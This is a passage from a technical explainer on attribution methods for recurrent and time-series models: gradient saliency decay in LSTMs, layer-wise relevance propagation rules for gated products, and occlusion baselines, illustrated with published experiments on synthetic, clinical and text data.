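In the four-step example, the raw gradient halves with each step back from the end. Saliency maps for trained recurrent networks often have the same shape, bright in the last few columns and almost blank before them. The blank part could mean that the model did not use the early steps, or that it used them in a way the gradient does not reflect.

### Why the gradient fades

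Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) study this effect in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They score each input by the absolute value of its gradient, which the chain rule expands into

$$\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T}\; G_T\, G_{T-1} \cdots G_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

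Each factor $G_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state $h_i$ with respect to the previous hidden state, $h_{i-1}$. The gradient for an input 50 steps from the end contains 50 of these factors, while the gradient for the last input contains none.

In an LSTM, the Jacobian is a sum of several terms. Most contain a recurrent weight matrix, because the previous hidden state feeds the candidate and all three gates. Ismail and colleagues argue that these terms die out under repeated multiplication if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, which leaves

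$$G_i \approx o_i \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_i)\big) \odot f_i$$

Multiplying this expression over many steps overstates the decay, because it applies the output gate and the slope of the tanh every time. The cell state passes from step to step without going through either. If we drop the recurrent-weight terms and follow the cell state, they appear only once, at the end:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}$$

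The forget gates therefore control how quickly the gradient fades. A gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of the gradient after 50 steps. The gradient fades much less over short sequences. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) found that "hate" still stood out in the gradient map of "I hate the movie that I saw last night", where only seven words follow it. A gate of 0.9 would leave 48% of the gradient after seven steps.

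The same product gives the fraction of an early contribution that remains in the cell. If the forget gates alone explain a low score at an early time step, the network has lost most of the early input and the map is correct.

But a network can retain an early input without remaining sensitive to small changes in it. One example is the one-number recurrent model $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with input (4, 0, 0, 0). The first reading pushes the hidden state close to 1, and the factor of 3 holds it there, so the output is 0.995. If the first reading were −4, the output would be −0.995. Yet the gradient at step 1 is about 270,000 times smaller than at step 4, because the tanh is nearly flat at every update. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would attribute the whole 0.995 to the first reading, the only one that differs from the baseline. Ismail and colleagues chose the raw gradient to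 represent more complex gradient methods, but it represents them poorly for this kind of memory.

### The box experiments

To test for the effect, Ismail and colleagues built artificial data with 100 time steps and 100 features. They filled each sample with random noise, then raised the values in a box of cells by 1 for one class and lowered them by 1 for the other. The box covers steps 0 to 30 in the early version, 30 to 70 in the middle version and 70 to 100 in the late version. In a mixed version, its position varies between samples.

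They compared four networks. The plain LSTM processes the sequence forwards, and the bidirectional LSTM processes it in both directions. The self-attention LSTM takes weighted averages of the hidden states from all steps before classifying. The fourth network uses their own design, input-cell attention. The table gives each map's weighted Jaccard similarity, with the model's accuracy in brackets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

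| Model | Early box | Middle box | Late box | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) | 0.000 (49.1%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.000 (51.5%) |
| Self-attention LSTM | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) | 0.060 (100%) |
| Input-cell attention LSTM | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) | 0.104 (77.6%) |

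The early-box result is weak evidence against the saliency method. At 53.4% accuracy, the plain LSTM had barely learned the task, so a map that ignores the early steps may describe the model correctly. The same applies to the mixed version. The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is odd, because its backward pass ends next to the box. It may have failed because the classifier read both passes at the last position, where the backward pass has seen only one step.

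The middle box is the clearer case. The plain LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it must have carried information from the box through 30 steps of noise. Its saliency map still scored 0.000, so the raw gradient missed input that the predictions depended on.

The score itself needs some care, though. Weighted Jaccard similarity divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, cell by cell:

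$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The comparison is with the input values, so a map scores higher if it matches the noise outside the box. If the box filled a tenth of the grid, a map with 1 in every box cell and 0 elsewhere would score about 0.09, while a map with 1 in every cell would score about 0.54. The 0.124 for input-cell attention is therefore better than it looks, but the ranking of the models is less certain. A map of very small numbers also scores close to zero, wherever they are. The plain LSTM's 0.000 on the middle box could therefore come either from a map that favours the end or from one that is faint everywhere, as in the tanh example.

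A brain-imaging experiment gives better evidence because part of its data carries no information about the correct class. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which of two tasks a person was performing in a scanner. In each recording, a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs with the highest saliency scores in the plain LSTM came from that period.

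That alone does not make the map unfaithful, since noise during the rest period can still disturb the final hidden state. A deletion test on the same LSTM gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. Removing the 10% of inputs ranked highest by the LSTM's own map lowered accuracy by 2%, while removing those ranked highest by the input-cell attention model's map lowered it by 6%. The plain LSTM therefore relied on inputs that its own gradient map ranked too low.

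### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Input-cell attention gives early inputs a shorter route to the output. At step $t$, the network collects all the inputs so far into a matrix $X_t$ with one row per step. It then computes

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $A_t$ contains one weight for every step up to $t$, and the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1. Each row of $M_t$ is therefore a weighted average of the inputs at those steps. In the experiments, the network averages these rows into a single vector, which the LSTM receives in place of $x_t$. At the last step, the first input enters the cell directly through its attention weight, so part of its gradient bypasses all the forget gates.

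This is a different model with its own biases. If the attention weights were uniform, the forget gate stayed at 0.9 and the other gates were fixed, the first of 100 inputs would have about eleven times as much total weight in the final cell as the last, because the first would enter every average and the last only one. Learned attention can offset this, and the similarity scores are about equal for early and late boxes. But with the box in mixed positions, the new model reached only 77.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for the self-attention LSTM.

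In the NeurIPS reviews (2019) of the paper, one reviewer points out that the design only adds attention over the inputs, so the LSTM behind it has the same vanishing gradients as before and the title is overstated. Another calls the new network "more of accumulative rather than sequential". Both points seem right. Someone choosing a model for a new project may well prefer one with more informative gradients, but a saliency map of the new network doesn't explain the predictions of an LSTM that a hospital already runs.

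In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) kept the LSTM's architecture but changed its training. Their procedure replaces the inputs that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalises the network if its output changes. They repeated the box experiment with three positions. With ordinary training, the LSTM's saliency maps were better the later the box appeared. With the new procedure, the maps highlighted the box equally well in all three positions.

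The time bias therefore depends on the learned weights, not just on the LSTM equations. But the procedure is not a complete remedy. The retrained LSTM's maps had lower precision than random scores with all six saliency methods, averaged over ten artificial data sets from the group's 2020 benchmark. The procedure also produces new weights, so the reviewers' objection applies here too.

### A prediction every five minutes

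The time bias takes another form when a model makes a prediction at every step. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. The task, taken from *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021), is to predict every five minutes whether failure will begin within the next 12 hours, provided the patient is not already in failure. One week of data has 2,016 steps, each with 231 features. The model is a small transformer, a network that relates steps to one another through attention. Its attention is causal, so a prediction should not draw on later steps.

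Yadav and Subbian show saliency maps for two patients, each at two consecutive time steps. The gradient methods and related Shapley-based methods gave the highest scores to the current step and highlighted almost nothing before it. The maps also changed markedly within five minutes, although a patient's condition rarely does. Yadav and Subbian consider both to be failures of the methods and recommend learned masks instead.

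The concentration of saliency on the current step may be accurate. On this task, Yèche and colleagues found that boosted decision trees given only the current values reached an AUPRC of 38.9 out of 100 for predicting failure. An LSTM with the full history reached 32.6, and the best sequence network reached 36.8. Shortening the history did not hurt the performance of the convolutional network or the transformer. On respiratory failure, it eventually hurt both, so a lack of saliency on past steps would be less plausible there. Yadav and Subbian's model is much more accurate, with an AUPRC of 68.05, and it may use history that the earlier networks did not.

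The column for the current time step also contains old information, because Yèche and colleagues fill gaps by repeating the last measurement. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Delta-XAI* that ordinary methods can then give high scores to values that were not measured at that time. Such a score may be faithful to the model, which did receive the value in that column, but it places the evidence later than it was measured.

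Another problem is that Yadav and Subbian took the maps while the patients were already in circulatory failure. The task has no valid label at those time steps, so the model was not trained to make predictions there.

Maps made five minutes apart can differ even if the model's behaviour has not changed. In the four-step example, the raw gradients of the linear score are (0.25, 0.5, 1) for the prediction at step 3 and (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1) for the one at step 4. The gradient for each of the first three readings halves, although the model applies the same rule at both steps. If a model relies mainly on the newest reading, the bright column moves with each prediction. Counting time steps back from each prediction would separate this expected shift from a real change in which features matter.

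### Scores on future steps

Yadav and Subbian also report that methods based on occlusion, ablation and permutation, which replace inputs and measure the change in output, sometimes gave nonzero scores to steps after the prediction. They describe this as letting future information influence the interpretation of the past. But if the model is causal, changing a later input doesn't change the prediction, so the score should be zero, and something other than the input replacement itself must be producing these scores.

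One possible explanation is the model. The original network, described in *Crossformer* (Zhang and Yan, 2023), embeds the series in segments of several steps each. If a causal variant blocks attention only between segments, a prediction early in a segment can still draw on later steps of the same segment. Such a leak would also raise accuracy, and the new model's AUPRC is nearly twice the standard transformer's 34.84, though a better architecture could also explain that gain. A leak within segments would not explain scores far into the future.

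The software could also be the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, and if it stays on afterwards, two runs on the same input will differ. A method that subtracts one run from another would then find small effects everywhere, including at future time steps, while the gradients for future inputs would still be exactly zero. This fits the report that the perturbation methods show the problem and that some of their maps look like random noise. Adding up effects over several predictions, or confusing the input time with the prediction time, would also put scores in the wrong columns.

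A simple way to narrow this down is to run the model twice on the same input, with dropout off, to confirm that the outputs match, and then change only the steps after hour 20. If the prediction for hour 20 changes, the model is leaking information from later steps. If it doesn't, the fault lies in how the software computes or displays the map.

### Combining the maps

Even a correct method produces too many scores to read. A single patient's week has 2,016 predictions, and scoring all 231 features at the current and earlier time steps for each one yields about 470 million scores. Yadav and Subbian note that there is no agreed way to combine them.

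The right way to combine saliency scores depends on what the reader wants to know. Averaging over predictions for each measurement time shows which readings mattered over the stay. Kim and colleagues do this with a sliding window. Averaging by distance from the prediction shows how far back the model usually relies on data, but it hides individual events. Temporal Integrated Gradients keeps only each reading's effect on the prediction at the same time step, so it omits delayed effects by design.

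Kim and colleagues prefer to explain the change between two predictions. Their model reads a window of fixed length that moves forward with time. For a linear attribution method that satisfies completeness and uses a fixed baseline, the change in the prediction splits into three parts:

$$\text{change} = \text{newest readings} + \text{change in effect of shared readings} - \text{readings that left the window}$$

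Suppose the model from the four-step example reads only three steps at a time and starts each window with an empty hidden state. Its output is 2 for the window (4, 0, 1) and 1.5 for (0, 1, 1). The newest reading adds 1, the shared reading of 1 at step 3 contributes 0.5 instead of 1, and losing the 4 from the window removes its contribution of 1. The total change is $1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. A map of the second prediction alone would not show that the output fell mainly because an old reading left the window.

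Subtracting two maps in this way requires aligning them by measurement time. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) stress in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* that subtracting the columns without aligning them would compare readings from different times.

Kim and colleagues also propose SWING, which replaces the zero baseline of integrated gradients with earlier windows from the same series. On hourly predictions of patient deterioration, removing the readings that SWING ranked highest changed the output more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients (scores of 23.9 and 13.4). Rajkumar and colleagues did not find SWING superior when they compared five methods on 50 predictions from artificial data-centre temperature data. *DeltaSHAP* uses Shapley values to explain changes between consecutive predictions.

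### Telling reliance on recent data from an artefact

To test whether a model really relies on recent data, one can replace the older data and measure how much the prediction changes. For example, the test could keep a patient's last six hours and replace the earlier hours with those of another patient, the donor. Repeating this with many donors measures how much the model depends on the older data. If the prediction hardly changes, a map that favours the last six hours is right. If it changes a lot and the map shows nothing before those hours, the map has missed earlier data that the model uses. The donor's readings should roughly match the patient's where the two parts join, because a sudden jump would create an off-distribution input. The earlier readings should be replaced in full, because a small change to them would miss memory of the kind in the tanh example.

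Artificial data allow a stricter test, in which the researcher moves the same signal through time and tracks both the saliency map and the model's accuracy. If the signal's saliency score falls as it moves earlier but accuracy holds, this suggests that the saliency method is causing the drop. If accuracy falls too, the model may be unable to use early signals.

Repeated measurements can make the test misleading on hospital records. If the laboratory measured lactate ten hours ago and the data repeat the result in every later column, replacing the older hours leaves the recent copies in place. The model would then appear to rely only on recent data even if the old lactate result decided its prediction. The test therefore has to replace the copies along with the original measurement. A saliency map of such data is easier to read if it adds the scores of all copies and assigns the total to the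 hour of the measurement.

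## Layer-wise relevance propagation through recurrent networks

The raw gradient multiplies slopes backwards through the network, so one slope near zero can reduce an early reading's attribution to almost nothing. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards one layer at a time, but it divides up the output itself. Each unit's score is called its relevance, and the relevance of an input value is its attribution.

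Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains LRP with the example of a woman who has two part-time jobs and pays tax on the total. Suppose she earns 300 from the first job and 100 from the second, and keeps 320 after tax. The tax is nonlinear, so there is no exact way to say how much of the 320 came from each job. The natural answer is to divide it in proportion to her gross pay, which gives 240 and 80. LRP divides relevance this way at every unit, starting from the class score.

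### The epsilon rule

Every unit passes on as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare it to the conservation of electric charge. For a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the epsilon rule gives each unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

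Each term of the sum thus receives relevance in proportion to its value. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. If two terms of 4 and −3.9 almost cancel and the relevance to divide is 1, the rule without $\varepsilon$ gives 40 and −39. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives 20 and −19.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. The constant $b_j$ also receives a share, which the rule does not propagate further. The attributions therefore sum to the class score minus whatever the constants and $\varepsilon$ absorb.

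An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it unchanged, as with the tax.

In the four-step example, the capped score is 1, and the cap passes this relevance to $h_4$. Since $h_4 = 0.5h_3 + x_4 = 1 + 1$, half goes to $x_4$ and half to $h_3$. At step 3, $h_3 = 0.5h_2 + x_3 = 1 + 1$, so the remaining 0.5 splits equally between $x_3$ and $h_2$. At step 2, $h_2 = 0.5h_1 + x_2 = 2 + 0$, so the last 0.25 goes entirely to $h_1$ and from there to $x_1$. The attributions for $x_1$ through $x_4$ are (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5).

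Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the same result as layer-wise relevance propagation. The two methods agree because $h_4$ is a weighted sum of the readings with no constant term, followed by a single function that is zero at zero. Scaling the readings up from zero keeps their contributions to $h_4$ in fixed proportion, and both methods divide the score in that proportion.

A constant term is enough to make LRP and integrated gradients give different attributions. If the last update adds a constant 2, then $h_4 = 4$, and LRP assigns half the score to the constant and (0.125, 0, 0.125, 0.25) to the readings. Integrated gradients assigns zero to every reading, because the constant alone brings the score to 1 at the baseline.

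LRP and integrated gradients also differ when there is a second nonlinearity. Suppose there is no constant, but the hidden state cannot exceed 2. The first reading then enters the hidden state as 2, $h_4$ is 1.75, and LRP gives about (0.14, 0, 0.29, 0.57). Integrated gradients still gives (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), because along its path the score has already reached its cap by the time the limit on the hidden state takes effect.

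LRP needs no explicit baseline, but an input of zero adds nothing to a weighted sum and so receives no relevance, just as it would in a method that uses a zero baseline.

### Multiplying a gate by a signal

Like DeepLIFT's rules, the epsilon rule does not cover the products in an LSTM, where each gate multiplies another quantity, which the LRP literature calls the signal. A product cannot be divided into separate contributions from its factors the way a sum can be divided into its terms. For example, when 0.8 is multiplied by 0.2, no part of the resulting 0.16 belongs to one factor alone.

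Using ordinary derivatives to assign relevance at a product of two factors doubles the total, because multiplying each factor by its derivative credits it with the whole product. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) call the LRP results of an earlier comparison inconclusive for recurrent networks because that comparison used ordinary derivatives at the products.

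Four of the tested rules do conserve relevance. Signal-take-all gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The proportional rule splits relevance in proportion to the gate value $z_g$ and the signal value $z_s$, so the gate's share is $z_g/(z_g + z_s)$. The absolute rule does the same with absolute values, and the half rule gives each factor 50%. The table shows how the rules divide a relevance of 1 in two cases.

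| Rule | Gate 0.8, signal 0.2 | Gate 0.8, signal −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | gate 0, signal 1 | gate 0, signal 1 |
| Proportional | gate 0.8, signal 0.2 | gate 4, signal −3 |
| Absolute | gate 0.8, signal 0.2 | gate 0.57, signal 0.43 |
| Half | gate 0.5, signal 0.5 | gate 0.5, signal 0.5 |

Relevance given to a gate continues back through the gate's weighted sum to the current input and the previous hidden state. The proportional rule (second column) can be unstable. Gates are always positive but signals can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero and the shares can become very large. In their sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues had to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 to keep this rule stable, compared with 0.001 for the others.

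### The argument for signal-take-all

One reason for signal-take-all is the purpose of the gates, which control the flow of information and are not meant to be information themselves. Arras and colleagues add a formal argument from deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats a unit's relevance as a function of the units below it, finds a nearby point where that function is zero, and expands the function around that point to first order. For a gated product, they model the relevance as

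$$\hat{R}(u_g, u_s) = \text{sigm}(u_g)\,\tanh(u_s)\; c$$

where $u_g$ and $u_s$ are the gate and signal before their activation functions and $c$ is a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function is zero only where $u_s = 0$. The nearest such point leaves the gate at its actual value. Moving from there to the observed point changes only the signal, so the signal receives everything.

The expansion is exact if the signal's activation function is the identity or a ReLU. With tanh and $u_s = 2$, the first-order term is about twice the available relevance.

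*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) derives the proportional rule by using a different reference point. It expands a product of two positive factors around a point where both equal $a$, then lets $a$ shrink to zero. The ratio of the two terms gives the rule. This derivation is looser, since the terms themselves vanish in the limit. Still, the deep Taylor argument supports signal-take-all only if the right comparison is with a case where the signal is absent and the gate is unchanged.

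In a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current input, signal-take-all scores each step by its term in the sum for the final cell state and treats the gates as fixed multipliers. This is a drawback because a reading that clears the cell by closing the forget gate gets no relevance for doing so.

### The Moneybag task

Arras and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line of cells, where it can pick up a Moneybag and Coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the Moneybag, and it receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM learns to predict this reward from four yes-or-no values per step: whether the agent has the Moneybag, whether it collected a Coin, and which of the two moves it made.

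They use an adapted LSTM with neither forget nor output gates:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $U_i$ holds the recurrent weights, and $a_g$ and $a_h$ are fixed positive numbers. The current input enters only through $z_t$, and the input gate depends only on the previous hidden state. Every contribution to the cell is positive, so they cannot cancel and bring the denominator in the proportional rule close to zero.

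The trained network stores that the agent has the Moneybag and uses this to open the input gate of a Coin counter. Signal-take-all assigns relevance to the Coins but none to the Moneybag. With the proportional and half rules, relevance flows through the input gates to the Moneybag and the moves that led to it, though a little remains at the input gate of the first step.

Suppose the gate is 0 before the Moneybag and 1 afterwards, and the agent then collects two Coins worth 1 each. Signal-take-all gives each Coin 1 and the Moneybag 0. If all the gate's relevance goes back to the Moneybag, the half rule gives each Coin 0.5 and the Moneybag 1. Both sets of attributions sum to 2, but without the Moneybag the reward would have been 0. Signal-take-all therefore credits the values the network added up but not the Moneybag, on which the total also depended. A hospital model could have the same structure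 if, for example, a drug given on the first night changed how the model processed every later heart rate.

The published evidence consists of heatmaps for individual episodes, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The adapted LSTM is also a different model, so it has the same drawback as input-cell attention. Arras and colleagues think it could solve the same problems as a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but leave the question to future work. The rules that highlighted the Moneybag do badly on standard LSTMs.

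### Tests on arithmetic and text

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step has two inputs. Most steps carry a random number in one input, and the two steps that matter carry their number in the other. The test sequences have 13 or 14 steps. A good map should give the two numbers attributions that rise and fall with their values, and give everything else zero.

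On the addition task, signal-take-all, gradient times input and occlusion (setting one step to zero and measuring the change in output) all perform almost perfectly. Subtraction is harder because the network must store which number came first. The table shows averages over 50 trained networks.

| Method, subtraction task | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
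|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| LRP, half | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

The proportional rule put about 15% of the relevance on the two numbers, no better than spreading it evenly over all the steps. Occlusion probably fails because the network was never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing.

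This test suits signal-take-all because the correct answer assigns relevance to the numbers and none to tracking their order, which the gates do in a network this small. With more memory cells, signal-take-all does worse on the same task. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates then also store some of the numbers' values.

The other experiment by Arras and colleagues is a deletion test on film reviews. The model, a bidirectional LSTM, chooses among five levels of sentiment with 46.3% accuracy. For 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, they removed up to three words in order of relevance, starting with sentences that the model had classified correctly. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in class probability, scores 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, gradient times input 66, the proportional rule 15 and the half rule −3.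 Occlusion has an advantage because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test. Signal-take-all scores almost as high with one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for every word.

When the words that counted most against the true class were removed from misclassified sentences, signal-take-all scored only 49. It was therefore much better at finding words that supported the correct class than words that opposed it.

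In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) test explanation methods without deleting words. In one test, they shuffle sentences from different newsgroup posts, join ten at a time and have a classifier predict the topic. A method scores a hit if its highest-ranked word comes from a post on the predicted topic. In the other test, a network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. A method scores a hit if its highest-ranked word is the subject, and only correct predictions are counted. Their version of LRP treats gates as fixed weights, which amounts to signal-take-all. The results below are for their LSTMs.

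| Method | Hits, mixed newsgroup posts | Hits, subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 79% | 86% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion of one word | 60% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 67% |
| Random word | 22% | 27% |

LIMSSE, which the paper introduces, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on fragments of up to six words. It does well when a short phrase is enough to identify the topic but poorly when the subject is far from the verb. Always choosing the last word before the verb would score 66%. LRP and DeepLIFT, with gates treated the same way, were the most consistent methods across both tests and all the networks. On a convolutional network, LRP and gradient times input performed almost equally well, as expected, because the two are identical if $\varepsilon$ is zero and the only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max pooling.

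The verb test assumes that the network uses the subject. Hao instead uses LRP to find out whether a larger LSTM does so. On two-word inputs such as "The senators", the network always chose the right verb form, but the noun had the larger relevance in only 65% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the rest, the larger score went to "the", which is the same in singular and plural. Hao attributes the high scores for "the" to the network, but they could equally be errors by LRP, and Poerner and colleagues would count each of them as a miss. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it cannot test the network and LRP at the same time.

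All these tests use text or toy numerical data. In a sentence, a few words can plausibly hold most of the relevance, but a patient's heart rate changes slowly, so many neighbouring hours can share the same evidence. Good results on text are therefore only weak evidence that LRP would find the right hours in a hospital record.

### Business records and delayed rewards

*XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker et al., 2020) applies signal-take-all to business process records. A bidirectional LSTM reads the activities so far in a case, such as a support ticket, and predicts the next one. Its predictions were correct 84% of the time for a software company's helpdesk (4,580 cases) and 75.5% of the time for a paint manufacturer's order handling (24,938 cases).

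In Weinzierl and colleagues' helpdesk heatmaps, "Resolve ticket" has high relevance for the prediction that the case will end. In the order data, recording an invoice receipt has high relevance for the prediction that the company will clear the invoice. These explanations are sensible, but anyone who knows the process could have guessed them from the data alone. The heatmaps cover only four cases, and Weinzierl and colleagues did not remove or change any activity to check that the network relied on it.

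RUDDER uses attribution to train reinforcement learning agents, which may receive a reward long after the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward and then spread that reward over the steps according to their contributions. They consider measuring these contributions with LRP, integrated gradients or the difference between successive predictions. Their reported experiments use the differences, although later descriptions often link RUDDER with LRP.

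They prefer differences because the other two methods use later events to score an earlier step. The same action could then earn a different reward depending on what happened afterwards, which makes learning noisier. In the Moneybag game, if the network predicts two Coins as soon as the agent has the Moneybag, its prediction rises from 0 to 2 at that step, so the Moneybag gets the entire reward and the predicted Coins get nothing. This division also sums to 2, but it credits changes in the network's prediction.

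RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 of 52 Atari games and ended with higher scores on 29. The gains were clearest on games with long delays before rewards. These results support giving agents their rewards earlier, but they are not evidence about LRP.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one way to treat an LSTM. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) predicts how long a machine will run before it fails. Its LSTM step divides relevance among input features by the absolute size of their weights:

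$$R_f = \sum_h \frac{|w_{f,h}|}{\sum_{f'} |w_{f',h}|}\, R_h$$

Here $w_{f,h}$ is the weight from feature $f$ to hidden unit $h$. The paper leaves the full backward pass through the LSTM out of its scope and calls this shortcut a basic form of LRP. But the formula omits the input values, so a sensor reading of zero gets the same share as a very large one. It also omits the gates and the recurrent weights, so it cannot trace relevance back from one time step to another.

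Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) follow relevance through the whole memory in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*. The networks they study process a series of events, each linking two people, and update a memory for each person with a gated recurrent unit. An event's score includes the relevance that passes through the memory updates it causes. Earlier methods for these networks mostly examined the final stage, after the memory was complete.

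In their planted-signal test, a simulated disease spreads among 500 people through 20 meetings per time step. A meeting between a sick and a healthy person passes on the infection with probability 0.9, or 0.1 if both wear masks. The network predicts who is infected with 81.6% accuracy, close to the best possible 84%. In one example shown, the 20 highest-scoring events included every link in the most likely chain of infection, while occlusion, gradient times input and a search method designed for these networks found at most the last few links. The new scores were also better on average at recovering complete chains.

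In this recurrent model, where the correct answer was known, LRP recovered early events that the other methods missed. But Xiong and colleagues still use the signal-take-all rule at every product, so an event that acts only by opening or closing a gate would receive no relevance. The infection data do not test for this separately.

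## Occlusion and Shapley values over time steps

Occlusion and related methods need only the model's outputs, whereas gradients and relevance propagation require access to the inside of the network. They replace part of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes, so they work on any classifier, including decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The result depends heavily on how much of the input is replaced at a time and what it is replaced with.

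### Replacing part of the input

Let $W$ be a set of cells and $B$ a grid of replacement values. The score of $W$ is the fall in the class score when the values in $W$ come from $B$ instead of $X$:

$$R_W = S_c(X) - S_c(X_{W \leftarrow B})$$

Ismail and colleagues included three versions in their benchmark. Occlusion replaces a contiguous region, such as all features at one time step or over several consecutive steps. Ablation replaces a single value or any chosen group of values. The two are the same calculation when they replace the same cells with the same values. Permutation shuffles a cell's values among the patients in a batch, so each patient gets another patient's reading for that feature and hour.

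A 48-hour stay with 28 features has 1,344 cells. Replacing them one at a time takes 1,345 model calls, including one for the unaltered input. Replacing whole hours takes 49 calls, and replacing non-overlapping eight-hour windows takes seven. Sliding an eight-hour window forward one hour at a time takes 42, and each hour's score is the average over the windows that contain it. Permutation takes the same number of calls per shuffle, but one shuffle gives each patient only one random replacement, so a stable score requires several shuffles.

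### What to put in the gap

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 128 at hour 44, 130 at hour 45 and 131 at hour 46, while blood pressure is falling. The average heart rate in the training data is 85. The table shows five ways to replace the 130.

| Replacement | New value | How the sequence becomes unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, in raw units | 0 | The heart stops between two fast readings |
| Training mean | 85 | The rate falls by 43 and recovers within two hours |
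| Last value carried forward | 128 | Barely for one hour, but an eight-hour window becomes a flat line |
| Random noise around the mean | 61, for example | The rate jumps, and a longer window zigzags |
| Another patient's value at hour 45 | 72, for example | A calm pulse accompanies falling blood pressure |

Any of these can create an off-distribution input, although researchers disagree about how much that matters. Carrying the last value forward looks the most realistic here, but the model still receives a fast heart rate at hour 45, so the score will be near zero even if the model relies on that reading. Some later methods generate a plausible value from the rest of the series instead.

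How missing values were handled in the training data also matters. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues filled missing vital signs with the mean for their mortality model. Average heart rates are therefore common in that model's training data, but the model may also have learned that an average value often indicates a missing measurement. If staff measure stable patients less often, replacing a reading with the mean could itself lower the predicted risk.

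Zero is often a poor substitute for absent data. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, trained a convolutional classifier on each of 49 two-class data sets and gave each classifier a series of zeros. For 42 of the data sets, the classifier chose a class with more than 95% confidence.

They also compared replacement values on artificial series containing two stretches of sine wave. A hand-written model counts the cycles and predicts the positive class if the two frequencies add up to more than 60. With zeros as the replacement, the attributions had a cosine similarity of −0.174 with the intended answer. The average training series gave 0.708, and real training series gave 0.906 but took about 100 times as long. A series close to the decision boundary gave 0.911. However, the intended answer is based on the difference between each frequency and 30, half the threshold, so it already assumes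 a comparison with the boundary. Attributions with the zero baseline instead explain why the model's output differs from its output for an all-zero series.

*Investigating the contribution of image time series observations to cauliflower harvest-readiness prediction* uses random training examples to fill in absent time points. Averaging over many examples makes the score depend less on any one of them but requires more model calls.

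### When one reading can stand in for another

In the four-step example, single-step occlusion assigns zero importance to every step, as the raw gradient does, because the remaining readings are enough to keep the score at its cap when any one is removed. Removing steps 3 and 4 together, however, halves the score to 0.5.

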